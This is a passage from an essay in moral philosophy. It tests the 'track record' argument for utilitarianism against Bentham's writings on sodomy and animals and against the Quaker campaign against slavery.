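# Early moral dissenters and what their track records show about methods of moral reasoning

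## The argument and the terms it needs

In most periods, a few people have rejected a moral view that nearly everyone around them held. On some questions, such as slavery, later generations came to agree with them. Several philosophers take this as evidence about how to reason. If people who reasoned in a certain way were often right before most others were, that way of reasoning may deserve trust on the questions people argue about now. This is the track record argument, and its standard example is Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English philosopher and legal reformer.

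About 1785 Bentham drafted *Offences Against One's Self*, an essay on sex between men that Louis Crompton first published in 1978. Bentham admitted at the start that he had looked for years for a sufficient reason why European nations treated such acts so severely, and "upon the principle utility I can find none." English law at the time prescribed hanging. The jurist William Blackstone noted that a man who consented to the act faced the same death as his partner, according to the summary in OutHistory's *William Blackstone*.

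The law against sodomy remained in force long after Bentham's death. Johnson (2019), in *Buggery and Parliament, 1533-2017*, traces the offence from a statute of 1533, which Parliament revived in 1562 and left in force until 1828, when a new Act kept the death penalty. In 1841 Parliament abolished the death penalty for rape but kept it for sodomy until 1861. In 1967, some 180 years after Bentham wrote, it decriminalised private acts between two consenting men aged 21 or over in England and Wales.

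In 1835, James Pratt and John Smith became the last Englishmen to hang for sodomy. Hensleigh Wedgwood, a police magistrate, wrote to the Home Secretary against the sentence, in a letter that The National Archives has transcribed. He granted that the offence was a heavy one against God, but called it the only crime that injures no individual. He thought the death penalty survived only because hardly anyone was brave enough to say something that others might take for a defence of the crime; Bentham had left his own essay on the subject unpublished.

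On this question, Bentham was an early moral dissenter, someone who rejected the moral view of most people around them before opinion changed. His claim that the law had no good ground for punishing these men was a bold claim, meaning a moral claim that contradicted the common view when he made it. Such claims need to be stated exactly, because in the same essay he calls the desire a "miserable taste", and he deserves credit only for what he wrote about punishment.

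Vindication is the later acceptance of a dissenter's view. A view can be vindicated in this sense without being true. A reasoning method is a way of reaching moral conclusions that a person can apply to new questions. One example is asking who suffers from an act and objecting to its punishment if nobody does. A strong feeling about a single case is not a method in this sense.

A method's hit rate is the share of all the bold claims reached by it that later generations accepted. If a method led its users to twenty bold claims and later generations accepted eight, its hit rate is 40 per cent. A list of the things Bentham got right is not enough to calculate a hit rate, because it leaves out the bold claims that later generations did not accept.

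Most authors who make the argument have utilitarianism in mind, the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being, counting everyone's equally. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell 2023), the opening chapter of an online textbook, divides the view into four elements. Consequentialism is the claim that one ought always to promote overall value. Welfarism is the claim that the value of an outcome depends wholly on the well-being of the individuals in it. Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it, and aggregationism means that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains. Bentham and his successor John Stuart Mill held a "classical" form, which takes well-being to be the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Rival theories deny at least one of the four elements. Many philosophers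 hold, for instance, that it is wrong to kill one person even to save five.

### Four premises

People have mostly made the track record argument in passing, in a few sentences of an interview or a lecture. Written out in full it needs four premises:

1. Certain early moral dissenters were right when most people around them were wrong.
2. Their successes are not a selected sample: they give a fair picture of the bold claims that the dissenters' method led to.
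3. Their method produced the successes.
4. The same method will work on moral questions that are still open.

So the method deserves trust on those open questions.

The argument is inductive, so its four premises, if all true, make the conclusion probable but not certain. A weakness in any premise lowers that probability, though not necessarily to zero.

Vacchablogga's blog essay *The argument from predictive success* (2019) gives the clearest explanation of why it matters that most people were wrong at the time. It compares two people building a moral theory. One works in 2019 and notices that the theory would deny women the vote. This person will revise the theory, so its final agreement with women's suffrage may reflect only what everyone already believes. Agreement with today's opinion is easy to achieve, and every major moral theory now has it. The other person works in 1789, when nearly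 everyone opposes votes for women. If this person's theory supports them, the result was almost certainly not added to match popular opinion, so, barring luck, the theory has probably got something right about morality.

The argument holds only if nobody has selected the successes, because almost any school of thought can look far-sighted if its admirers choose the examples afterwards. The method must also have produced the successes, rather than something else about the dissenters, such as a tolerant upbringing, that would have led them to the same views whatever theory they held.

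The argument still has to get from old questions to open ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers some support for this step in *Future-proof ethics*. He points out that people can guess fairly well how a vase will fall from a desk, but that the law of gravitation does much better in situations nobody has met before. A small set of well-examined moral principles might have the same advantage over case-by-case intuition. However, physicists could test the law of gravitation on new cases as they came up, while someone applying a moral principle to a new case has no comparable test.

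William MacAskill, the philosopher who has argued hardest for the comparison with science, concedes this point. In a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he said that people get no empirical feedback on moral questions and can discover their mistakes only by moral reflection. He was discussing another subject, but the remark also applies to the premise that the dissenters were right. Astronomers can confirm a predicted planet by observing it, but the only confirmation of Bentham's claims is that later people agreed with them on reflection, or that present-day readers find that they agree.

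How much that matters depends partly on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a dissenter who was right recognized a moral truth early, and later agreement is at best a sign of that truth. Karnofsky likes the argument but describes himself as a "quasi-realist", someone who looks for the principles that people would embrace if they were more thoughtful and better informed. On that view, a dissenter was right if they adopted such principles before others did. Both positions allow the claim that most people were wrong. Someone who thinks that nothing is right or wrong has to reject that claim, and therefore the whole argument.

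### Who has made it, and how strongly

MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In the 2018 interview he named the track record as one of at least half a dozen strong arguments for utilitarianism, and called it "very compelling". He said that we judge scientific theories largely by their predictions, and can do something similar with moral theories by looking at the bold claims of their early proponents. Bentham and Mill argued for votes and education for women, sexual freedom and the decent treatment of animals. MacAskill contrasted them with Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher of duty, who thought masturbation worse than suicide, opposed organ donation and ranked the races by moral worth.

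The comparison stems from a worry that common sense may be wrong about morality. People in the past held appalling views with complete confidence, so it would be surprising if we held none. MacAskill argued that a theory designed to fit our intuitions will preserve any errors they contain, and that we need a theory that can expose those errors, as utilitarianism has done before.

He cautioned that the sample is much smaller than in science, and that Bentham and Mill held opinions on colonialism that he found distasteful. He also put his credence in consequentialism at only about 50 per cent, because so many other philosophers reject it. He found the argument compelling but treated it as one consideration among others.

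Julia Markovits had made much the same case earlier in *Utilitarianism, part 1* (2014), a short lecture for the online series Wireless Philosophy. After listing many of Bentham's causes, from prison reform and the right to divorce to the abolition of slavery, Markovits judged that Bentham was ahead of his time largely because he was a utilitarian, and that this "counts heavily in favor of it as a moral theory". The verdict is more notable because Markovits is not a utilitarian, according to Vacchablogga. But the lecture supports the claim that Bentham's theory led him to these causes only with the words "I would think".

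In Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), the philosopher Tyler John, a classical utilitarian, repeated the comparison with scientific prediction and added an older example, the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China from the fifth century BC. The Mohists tested policies by asking whether they benefited everyone, which they took to mean more order, a larger population and greater wealth. On that basis they condemned aggressive war, mass conscription and taxing peasants to build palaces. If the case holds up, it helps with the small sample, because the culture of Georgian England cannot explain the Mohists' views. John stated the inference cautiously, saying that some people regard it as a powerful argument for utilitarianism.

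Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, seems to mean something else. In The Good Fight's *Peter Singer on How to Reduce Suffering* (2021), a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, Singer described utilitarianism as a reforming impulse and listed evils its followers had opposed, including slavery, cruelty to animals and the persecution of gay people. He said he was happy to belong to a tradition that moves people to act. He was praising the theory's effects. Using those effects as evidence that the theory is true would be circular, because it would assume that a moral theory should be judged by its results, which is close to what utilitarians and their opponents disagree about.

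MacAskill is more guarded in the textbook he wrote with Meissner and Chappell five years after his interview. They write that we cannot learn directly from history which moral theory is correct. They still think utilitarian reasoning has a strong record of contributing to moral progress, and they take this to suggest that there may be something morally healthy in it. They therefore recommend only that people check their moral and political views against utilitarian principles.

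Karnofsky makes a claim of about the same strength. He wants an ethics whose decisions will look better in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress, than the ones our peers have trained us to make. His candidate combines a minimal utilitarianism with the principle that every being capable of pleasure and suffering counts. He calls the record of people like Bentham "interesting and suggestive" but "far from a slam dunk", and he agrees with critics that utilitarians may have been ahead of their time even if utilitarianism was not.

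### A theory, a method or a kind of person

These authors do not all defend the same conclusion. MacAskill, in 2018, and Markovits argued for a moral theory. Vacchablogga reconstructs this version of the argument as an inference to the best explanation: many of the early utilitarians' bold claims are true, the best explanation is that utilitarianism is true, and so utilitarianism is probably true. But much less than the whole of utilitarianism would explain many of these successes. For example, someone who merely refused to draw arbitrary lines between groups of people could have supported votes for women in 1789. The essay also considers a comparative version, on which the record shows only that utilitarianism is closer to the truth than Kant's ethics. This claim is weaker, but supporting it requires a fair sample of the bold claims on both sides.

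Bentham reached his conclusion about sodomy by asking whether the act harms anyone, and the case for women's suffrage comes from counting women's interests equally. These successes don't test the idea that most critics of utilitarianism object to, that a large enough total of benefits to some people can justify a grave harm to another, because neither conclusion depends on it.

This does not undermine an argument for a method. Wedgwood's letter of 1835 shows that a person can use a method without relying on a theory. He set out no general theory of ethics and believed the act was a sin, yet he asked who was injured, found nobody, and concluded that the state should not kill for it. If questions of that kind have a high hit rate, people have reason to ask them about present-day practices whether or not utilitarianism is true. The four premises fit this conclusion best, and the textbook reaches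 roughly the same one.

As a fallback, Karnofsky suggests that the record may at least show that the kind of person drawn to utilitarianism and to concern for all sentient beings is also the kind who makes moral judgements ahead of their time. He takes that as a reason to give serious weight to what such people think today. Whether their method or their temperament explains the record makes a large practical difference. If the method explains it, anyone can learn the method and expect to do better. But if the explanation is a temperament, such as unusual sympathy or indifference to what the neighbours think, teaching the method to people who lack that temperament might achieve very little, and it would make more sense to find the people who have it and listen to them.

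## Bentham on same-sex acts and on animals

If a method led Bentham to his conclusions, it should be visible in the texts where he worked them out, which include his essay on sodomy and a long footnote on animals. Both belong to the same project. Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, explains that Bentham planned a code of criminal law in which every offence would need a justification. The code was to follow an introductory volume, which Bentham printed in 1780 and published in 1789 as *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*.

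Bentham thought an act belonged in the penal code only if it was "mischievous", meaning that on balance it caused pain or took away pleasure, and only if punishing it would prevent more harm than the punishment caused. He called the harm to a victim and the victim's family primary mischief. Secondary mischief falls on the wider public, either as alarm, the fear of suffering the same thing, or as danger, the chance of suffering it. A robbery hurts the person robbed, but it also alarms the neighbours and may put them in danger.

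### Three alleged harms

In "Offences Against One's Self", Bentham asked whether sex between men caused pain, alarm or danger. He argued that it caused the partners no pain, since both were willing. If one was unwilling, the act was a different offence, "a kind of rape". It caused no alarm, because people who didn't want to take part had nothing to fear. The only danger was that others might copy the act, which would do no harm if the act itself did none.

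Most of the essay deals with less direct harms that respected writers had alleged. Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, thought the practice weakened men. Bentham granted that this would be a real reason to object to it, but only if the practice weakened men more than ordinary sex, which was also tiring and which the law did not punish on that ground. He knew of no argument from physiology that it did. He also argued from history that the practice was common in Greece and Rome, whose soldiers were reputed to be hardier than any in modern Europe, and rare among the Scots, who had no such reputation. Montesquieu had worried most about the passive partner. Bentham answered that Julius Caesar had taken that part in his youth and was still considered "a man of tolerable courage".

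Comparing whole nations is a crude test, and Bentham partly saw why. He allowed that the practice might have weakened the ancients a little and that their military training had more than made up for it. His evidence therefore makes a large effect hard to believe but doesn't rule out a small one.

Voltaire had written that sex between men would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that men who have sex with men usually have sex with women too, and that pregnancy lasts so long that a man needs less than a hundredth of his sexual capacity to father as many children as he otherwise would. He also argued that the food supply limits a population, whatever people's desires are, and that Greece, where the practice was most conspicuous, had so many people that it repeatedly had to send some abroad. Finally, he argued from consistency that because universal celibacy would end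 the human race, if concern for population justified burning sodomites, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

He took the third charge, that the practice robs women, more seriously. Women's interests, he wrote, deserve "just as much attention, and not a whit more" than men's. He then asked which women would lose. Wives whose husbands had no such inclination would not, and neither would women who escaped seduction and a life of prostitution because men's attention had gone elsewhere. That left women who would otherwise have found husbands. He thought there would be few of them, because men also marry for children, family alliances and lasting company. A married man might be unfaithful with other men, but this would hurt his wife only to the extent that it added to the affairs he would have had with women anyway. Even if women did lose something, he argued, it would not follow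 that the state should punish anyone, because punishment is wrong if it does as much harm as the offence or if something milder would work.

This list omits boys, although much of Bentham's ancient evidence concerns men and boys. He notes that the Greeks called the practice the love of boys and that males remained objects of desire for only a few years. Sverdlik reads the essay as a defence of sex between consenting adults and finds the word "paederasty" misleading, and Bentham does say that parents should deal with sexual misconduct by the young. But Bentham never asks whether the boys were harmed. Later opinion accepted his conclusion only for adults.

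The law, however, had obvious victims. An assault or theft leaves evidence, but an act between willing partners may leave none, so anyone who had been alone with a man for a few minutes could make a credible accusation. Robbers used the threat of an accusation to extort money, and Bentham reported that some timid men had almost ruined themselves paying before they dared to face a trial.

### Antipathy, and whether Bentham felt it

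Having found no injured party, Bentham asked why the punishment was so severe. He argued that legislators who care about harm should outlaw the most obvious harms first. Yet England had punished sodomy with death before it punished the malicious destruction of property at all, and at a time when maiming a man brought only prison and a fine. He concluded that the punishment really came from antipathy. In his view, people confuse what is physically disgusting with what is morally wrong, and someone who would hate to do a thing easily comes to want others punished for doing it. His example was James I, who hated Anabaptists and tobacco. The times allowed the king to burn an Anabaptist, but he could only write a book against tobacco.

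Tracing a belief to disgust can't show that it is false, since people may be disgusted by things that are also harmful. Bentham's explanation has some force because he offered it only after he had examined the stated reasons and found them inadequate.

Public disgust at sex between men created a problem for Bentham's own theory, which counts every pain, including what people suffer when they think about an act they find revolting. Bentham admitted that this pain counted, and even that the pleasure people took in seeing the offender suffer was one more reason to punish. But he argued that the pain rested on prejudice, so better information could reduce it. He also argued that if dislike justified punishment, there would be no limit to who could be punished. A king could punish anyone he disliked, and so could a majority, and a Protestant who burned sodomites on this ground could not object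 when the Portuguese burned Jews. Finally, he thought public hatred already punished these men more than enough.

Sverdlik thinks the difficulty is serious. Bentham had claimed in the *Introduction* that the pleasure others take in a punishment never equals the pain of the person punished, which is plausible if there is one spectator but much less so if there are a million. Likewise, in a sufficiently intolerant country, the total disgust might outweigh whatever two men gain. Bentham's replies make this less likely but do not rule it out. Most people who admire the essay today admire Bentham's refusal to let disgust decide the matter. Utilitarian arithmetic alone does not guarantee that refusal, which matters for anyone who wants to credit the theory with the result.

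Bentham's vocabulary suggests that he shared the common distaste for same-sex acts. He writes of an "abomination", a "depraved taste" and a "preposterous propensity", and when he compares the practice to eating carrion, he counts himself among those who prefer fresh meat. Sverdlik points out that Bentham considered publishing the essay and may have thought he had to repeat conventional attitudes. His rough notes from just before he wrote it also speak of a "depraved appetite", which is slight evidence that he was sincere, though he may have had readers in mind there too. His conclusion is more likely to have come from his reasoning if the distaste was real, because it then went against his feelings. If he was pretending, a private sympathy could have led him to it instead.

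### The essays of 1814 to 1817

Bentham returned to the subject in his sixties. Quinn (2016), in *Jeremy Bentham on liberty of taste*, dates three essays to the spring of 1814, the summer of 1816 and August 1817. Bentham reused large parts of the first, "Of Sexual Irregularities", in the second.

In 1785 he had mostly argued that the practice did no harm, but now he stressed how much good the prohibition prevented. *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (Schofield, 2014) summarises his argument that sex was for most people the most intense and purest of pleasures, and that law, religion and public opinion were therefore suppressing an enormous amount of happiness by confining sex to married couples trying to have children. He had also become more precise about the word "unnatural", which he said meant only "not common". He defined a taste as a disposition to get pleasure from something.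 Quinn explains that, on this definition, a taste can be called bad only if it tends to cause harm.

Bentham later reversed his view of how same-sex acts' effect on population counted, using the same method, because he had changed his mind about a fact. In 1785 he defended the acts against the charge that they reduced the population, and said that it would be wrong to encourage them for the sake of population. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population always tends to outgrow the food supply. Bentham was convinced, and he then listed adding no mouths to feed as an advantage of non-procreative sex.

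Calzetta (2014), reviewing the published edition of these essays, called their approach to sexuality "completely in tune with our current sensibilities". That is fair for consenting adults, but Bentham also defended infanticide in his sexual writings of this period. Schofield reports that Bentham thought it better for an unmarried mother to destroy her newborn child than to be driven into prostitution and an early death, and kinder to kill an infant at birth than to let it live in suffering. Any estimate of how often Bentham's bold claims were right has to include these.

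### The footnote on animals

In the footnote to chapter 17 of the *Introduction*, which also circulates separately as *A Utilitarian View*, Bentham named other human beings and animals as the two kinds of beings under human direction that are capable of happiness. He wrote that the lawyers of antiquity had neglected animals' interests, and so the law classed animals as things. His explanation, which does not justify the neglect, was that laws grew out of mutual fear and animals had never been able to make people afraid enough to bargain with them.

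He then wrote that in many places the law still treated slaves exactly as English law treated animals. The French, he said, had already recognised that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. People might one day see that the number of legs, hairy skin or a tail is no better reason. He was appealing to consistency, since someone who rejects skin colour as a ground for permitting cruelty has to explain why some other bodily difference should be one.

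Bentham gave two independent answers to the objection that humans, unlike animals, can reason and talk. The first is that reason and speech do not separate all humans from all animals, because a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. The second is that it would not matter if they did. The question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" The second answer is stronger, because tormenting someone is wrong on account of the suffering it causes, and being less able to reason doesn't reduce that suffering.

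Yet Bentham saw good reason to let people eat animals. Humans gain from it, he wrote, and the animals "are never the worse". He argued that animals do not spend their lives dreading death as humans do, and that being killed by humans is usually quicker and less painful than a natural death, and always could be. He also allowed the killing of animals that molest people, but he could find no reason to let people torment them.

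A short manuscript Bentham wrote for the penal code, which Sverdlik describes, defines the offence of cruelty to animals as "wantonly" hurting or worrying any animal, and counts as an animal any being susceptible to pain, including fish and insects. It makes broad exceptions, allowing people to chastise animals moderately, use them for food, medicine or work, defend themselves against them, and experiment on them to gain knowledge. Two of Bentham's three reasons for the law concern humans: cruelty to animals may lead a person on to crimes against people, and cattle that drovers have maltreated panic in the streets and cause damage. The third is the animals' own pain, which he says concerns any benevolent mind. He was therefore making the bold claim that wanton cruelty should be a crime, partly for the animals' sake, but not that people should stop using animals.

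Sverdlik finds a mistake in the manuscript's argument about killing. Bentham writes that killing a man is the worst of crimes because of the terror it strikes into other men, and that since animals feel no such terror, killing them "is nothing". But if pleasure is the only good, death is bad mainly because it deprives the victim of future pleasures, and a cow with pleasant years ahead loses something too. Bentham accepted this kind of reasoning elsewhere, when he held that stopping someone from coming into property could be an offence because of what the person would miss. On Sverdlik's reading, Bentham's own principles should have made him more doubtful about slaughter than he was. Opinion in his day overwhelmingly favoured eating meat, and he agreed with it here on an argument that his theory doesn't support.

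### The harm test

The essay and the footnote follow much the same procedure, which a reader could apply to a practice today:

1. Name the victim. List everyone the practice could hurt, including people only distantly affected and any animal that can feel pain.
2. Name the harm. Say what each of them would suffer or lose. "Unnatural" and "impure" are not answers, because they describe nobody's suffering.
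3. Check the facts. Work out what would be observable if the harm were real, and look for it, preferably in places where the practice is common. See whether practices that everyone permits do the same harm.
4. Discount disgust. Do not treat other people's dislike of the practice as an injury to them.

If the question is whether to make something a crime, Bentham would also ask whether the punishment would do more harm than the offence.

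The test can justify prohibiting acts as well as permitting them. Bentham used it to argue that English law should stop punishing same-sex acts and start punishing cruelty to animals. In the case of animals, the feeling he had to discount was indifference, since most people were not troubled enough by the suffering to count it.

Bentham applied the same approach to usury, which in his time meant lending money above a legal maximum rate of interest. The supposed victim is the poor borrower, and the supposed harm is that he pays too much. On the facts, Bentham argued that the borrower had agreed to the loan and knew his own situation, which the legislator did not. That left only the general dislike of moneylenders, which the fourth step sets aside, so he concluded that the law should leave interest rates alone. In a letter of 1786, which Sverdlik quotes, he called it an old maxim of his that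 interest should be free, like "love and religion". The third step is much weaker here than in the essay on sodomy. Bentham needed evidence that desperate borrowers judge well, but he mostly relied on a generalisation that people know their own business. Many countries still cap the interest on consumer loans, so this claim has had a more mixed reception than the one about sodomy.

The test also depends on what its user believes. In the essay on sodomy, Bentham calls masturbation the "most incontestably pernicious" of all sexual irregularities. He says it ruins health and that "Physicians are all agreed about it." Physicians did largely agree, but they were wrong. Bentham opposed punishing masturbation, but only because he thought no punishment could affect something so easily hidden. In the interview described earlier, MacAskill used Kant's horror of masturbation to show how much better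 the utilitarians had done. Bentham's reasons differed from Kant's, but he was no better than his contemporaries at judging whether the practice was bad for people.

Someone using this method can also overlook a victim. In a short passage of the essay, Bentham argues that the law should ignore sex with animals because it would never become common enough to do political harm. He calls the animal a "sensitive creature" and objects to the custom of burning it afterwards, but he does not ask whether the act itself hurts it, even though he says in his footnote that this is the question that matters. He held the same position in the 1810s, when, according to Schofield's *Jeremy Bentham* (2024), he proposed freeing all consensual sexual activity from legal interference, including activity with other species. It is hard to see how an animal's consent could be established.

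John Stuart Mill objected to the fourth step. In an essay discussed in *Bentham and the Arts* (Julius, Quinn and Schofield, 2020), he complained that Bentham could not bear to hear anyone speak of good or bad taste. Mill thought that people's likings reveal a great deal about their characters, such as whether they are generous or callous. Enjoying the sight of suffering, for example, might reveal callousness even in someone who causes none. But Mill was talking about whom to admire, and he agreed that the moral view of an action comes first. His objection does not undermine Bentham's test as a guide to what the state should punish, but it casts doubt on the test as a guide to everything people care about in one another.

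### What Bentham kept to himself

Publishing on sodomy was dangerous. Sverdlik cites a count of fifty men hanged for sodomy in England between 1805 and 1832. Those convicted of a lesser charge stood in the pillory, where, Schofield notes, an angry crowd could kill them. Bentham's notes show that he expected people to accuse him of the practice if he defended it.

In 1779 Bentham planned to enter his penal code for a prize offered by the Economical Society of Berne, and wrote to ask its secretary whether entrants should state their opinions on "crimes of impurity" openly. He said he had written down his own for his private satisfaction and was unsure whether to show them to anyone. The *Introduction* of 1789 never mentions sodomy. In 1823 he published the first part of *Not Paul, but Jesus*, an attack on the teachings of St Paul, under a pseudonym, but the material on sex stayed in manuscript.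 According to Quinn, the posthumous edition of his collected works also left out the essays of 1814 to 1817. They remained among his papers at University College London until scholars there published them in 2014.

These dates matter to the track record argument because later agreement with a dissenter is weaker evidence that the dissenter was right if the dissenter's own writings helped produce it. The essay on sodomy first appeared in print in 1978, eleven years after Parliament decriminalised private acts between men, so it cannot have influenced the people who changed the law.

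Bentham may still have had some indirect influence. The *Introduction* was in print throughout, and it taught that acts between consenting people do no mischief to the parties, so a reformer could have drawn the conclusion Bentham left out. Others were also reaching that conclusion without his help. An edition of Voltaire published in the 1780s included an added note calling for consensual same-sex acts to be decriminalised, and France decriminalised sodomy in 1791.

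By contrast, Bentham published his footnote on animals in 1789, and he was still alive when Parliament passed its first statute against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822. Some of the statute's supporters may well have read him, though he was not the first English author to condemn cruelty to animals.

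## The Quaker opponents of slavery

When Bentham published his footnote in 1789, Quakers in Pennsylvania had been arguing about slavery for a century. The Quakers, or Society of Friends, are a Protestant group that began in England in the mid-17th century. They had no priests, refused to fight in wars and believed that every person has access to an inner light from God. Each local group held a monthly meeting for business, which could send hard questions up to a quarterly meeting and then to a yearly one. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which covered Pennsylvania and New Jersey, banned its members from holding slaves in 1776, 31 years before Parliament abolished the British slave trade.

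The Quakers who secured the ban were dissenters among their fellow Quakers too. The ban came 88 years after their first written protest, and they used little of the reasoning found in Bentham.

### The Germantown protest of 1688

The protest came from four men in Germantown, near Philadelphia. They belonged to a community of Dutch and German Quakers who had crossed the Atlantic for religious freedom and found English Quakers holding Africans as slaves. Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026) reproduces their text in modern spelling.

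They began with the Golden Rule and asked whether any reader would agree to be sold as a slave for life. Europeans at sea already feared that a strange ship might be Turkish and that its crew would sell them into slavery, and the four men thought it was worse for Christians to do the same. They wrote that the rule covers all people, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are."

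They next argued that slave traders had brought most of these people to America against their will and had stolen many of them. Quakers agreed that stealing was wrong, so they ought not to buy stolen people either, and ought to help free them. Owners also took wives from their husbands and gave them to other men, which made the owners responsible for adultery. And Quakers who had come to Pennsylvania for liberty of conscience had no good reason to deny others liberty of the body.

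The four men also made two more practical points. Europeans were hearing that Quakers handled men like cattle, and some no longer wanted to emigrate. The men also asked what pacifist owners would do if their slaves rebelled, and whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as the owners had to keep them enslaved. They ended by asking anyone who disagreed to show them that Christians were at liberty to treat people this way.

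The argument from the Golden Rule is hard for anyone who accepts the rule to reject, unless they can name a relevant difference between themselves and the slave. The argument from theft is narrower because it depends on how a person came to be a slave. It does not obviously cover a child born to enslaved parents in Pennsylvania.

Nobody took up the challenge. The monthly meeting added a note, quoted on the history website Bunk, calling the matter so weighty that it was "not expedient for us to meddle with it here." According to Mueller's *Protest, 1688*, the quarterly meeting also found the matter too weighty to decide, and the Yearly Meeting thought it improper to judge something that concerned so many other places.

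### Morgan, Lay, Woolman and Benezet

Cadwalader Morgan, a Quaker minister, came to oppose slavery in 1696. He had thought of buying a slave so that he would have more time for other duties, such as going to meetings. According to Mueller, he then worried about having to punish the slave if he behaved badly, or leaving him alone in the house with a woman. He waited for God to show him what to do and concluded that he "had no freedom to buy". Most of the considerations he wrote down were about the trouble a slave would cause him, but he made his decision because of an inward sense that God forbade the purchase.

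Benjamin Lay had seen slavery in Barbados before he moved to Philadelphia around 1731. *Quakers and Slavery* (Soderlund, 1985), the standard study of how Quakers in the region changed their minds, describes how Lay tried to make slaveholders feel what they were doing. He took a Quaker family's child to show the family how African parents felt when slavers stole their children. One winter he stood outside a meeting house with one bare foot in the snow. HistoryNet reports that when people leaving the service warned him he would fall ill, he told them they pretended compassion for him but felt none for the half-clothed slaves in their own fields.

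In 1737 Lay published a book whose title called all slave-keepers apostates, people who have abandoned their faith. The next year he came to the Yearly Meeting with a sword and military dress hidden under a plain coat. He told the slaveholders there that they might as well throw off the plain coat too, then stabbed a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the people sitting nearby. The meeting repudiated his book and announced that Quakers were not responsible for his conduct. Accounts of his formal expulsion differ. Soderlund writes that his meeting in England had disowned him years before, while according to HistoryNet the meeting at Abington, Pennsylvania, did so after the book appeared.

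Soderlund argues that John Woolman suited the 1750s in a way that Lay had not suited 1738. In 1742 Woolman's employer in New Jersey asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but told his employer and the buyer that he was uneasy about it. Four years later he drafted an essay against slavery, but he waited until 1754 to publish it. Kaharas calls it the most widely distributed antislavery essay by a Quaker up to then.

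The tone of Woolman's *Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* is much milder than Lay's. In the introductory remarks, Woolman said that he wrote with reluctance and had kept to general terms, because men who seemed to mean well disagreed on the subject. On the title page he quoted Christ's words from the Gospel of Matthew, that whatever people did to "the least of these my brethren" they did to him. To a Christian reader, this implies that anyone who mistreats a slave also mistreats Christ.

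Woolman's second essay, from 1762, answered a common defence of slavery that the argument from theft had not addressed, that some captives had deserved it. Woolman granted that some might be unfit for liberty because of their cruelty. But he argued that a buyer who relied on this would need full knowledge of the captive's crimes and of anything in the captive's favour, which was very hard to get. Even if the parents deserved to be slaves, their innocent children did not.

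Woolman also travelled to visit slaveholders in their homes. He would not accept their hospitality without paying for the work their slaves did for him. He gave up sugar, rum and dyed cloth because slaves had helped to produce them. When local Quakers refused to let a Black couple marry in the meeting house, he offered his own home for the wedding.

Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, campaigned alongside Woolman and wrote pamphlets that brought the case against slavery to a wider public. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown, a historian of British abolition, names Benezet as the only opponent of slavery he can think of for whom no other purpose mattered as much. Thomas Clarkson, a leader of the British campaign that began in the 1780s, later drew a map of the movement's sources that included both Benezet and Lay. Because the Quakers' writings helped bring about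 the later agreement with them, that agreement is weaker evidence in their favor than it is for Bentham, whose essay on sodomy was unpublished.

### How their reasoning differed from Bentham's

Soderlund groups the Quaker arguments under three beliefs that nearly all Quakers professed. The first was that all people are equal in the sight of God. Opponents of slavery reasoned that a master who could force a slave to obey could also keep that slave from reaching God, for example by splitting up a married couple and practically forcing them into adultery. The second was non-violence. Slaveholders answered that they treated their slaves well and never beat them, but critics pointed out that these people had been captured by force and that only force, or the threat of it, kept them enslaved. The third was that Quakers should avoid idleness and display. Critics said that owning slaves was a way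 to show off wealth and that it made owners and their children lazy.

Some of the Quakers' reasoning overlaps with Bentham's harm test. They identified a victim, and the Germantown protesters rejected skin colour as a ground for mistreating anyone a century before Bentham did so in his footnote. Woolman's demand for evidence of the captives' crimes resembles the test's step of checking the facts.

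The Quakers took it as settled that theft, adultery and war were wrong, and argued that slavery involved all three, rather than starting from how much suffering it caused. Such an argument is persuasive to people who accept the rules, but it gives nobody a reason to question them. A person who reasoned this way about sodomy in 1785 would probably have accepted the Bible's condemnation of it without looking further.

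The Quakers also treated feelings in almost the opposite way from Bentham, who wanted legislators to set aside their disgust and look for an injury. Morgan and Woolman took inward unease to be a possible message from God and waited to see where it led, while Lay tried to produce such feelings in others. The feelings they trusted happened to be mostly compassion for someone who was suffering. If Bentham's contemporaries had trusted their disgust in the same way, they would have had one more reason to hang men for sodomy.

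The refusal to use slave-made goods shows another difference. One man giving up sugar had no noticeable effect on the sugar trade, so if only consequences counted, the only reason to do it was to set an example. Woolman hoped that his example would persuade people, but he also wrote that he wanted to keep clear of everything connected with war, in America or Africa. That would have been a reason to refuse the sugar even if nobody had been watching. The Quakers' worry about what slavery did to owners is closer to Bentham's view that cruelty to animals might lead people to commit crimes against humans. But Bentham objected to the pain of the later victims, whereas the Quakers thought the owners' pride and laziness were bad in themselves.

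Therefore, if early success is evidence for a method, the Quakers' success in opposing slavery supports their own method rather than utilitarian reasoning. Their method drew on scripture, conscience and an aversion to taking part in wrongdoing. The main thing they shared with Bentham was the refusal to let a bodily difference exclude anyone from moral concern.

### Did Woolman discover a moral truth?

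Philip Kitcher used Woolman's case as important evidence in *The Ethical Project* (2011), a book about moral progress. Kitcher thinks that people developed ethics over tens of thousands of years to deal with their frequent failure to respond to one another's needs, and that moral progress does not come from discovering existing truths. On his reading, Woolman was unusually sensitive to what slaves suffered, and his unease started conversations that changed what his community would accept.

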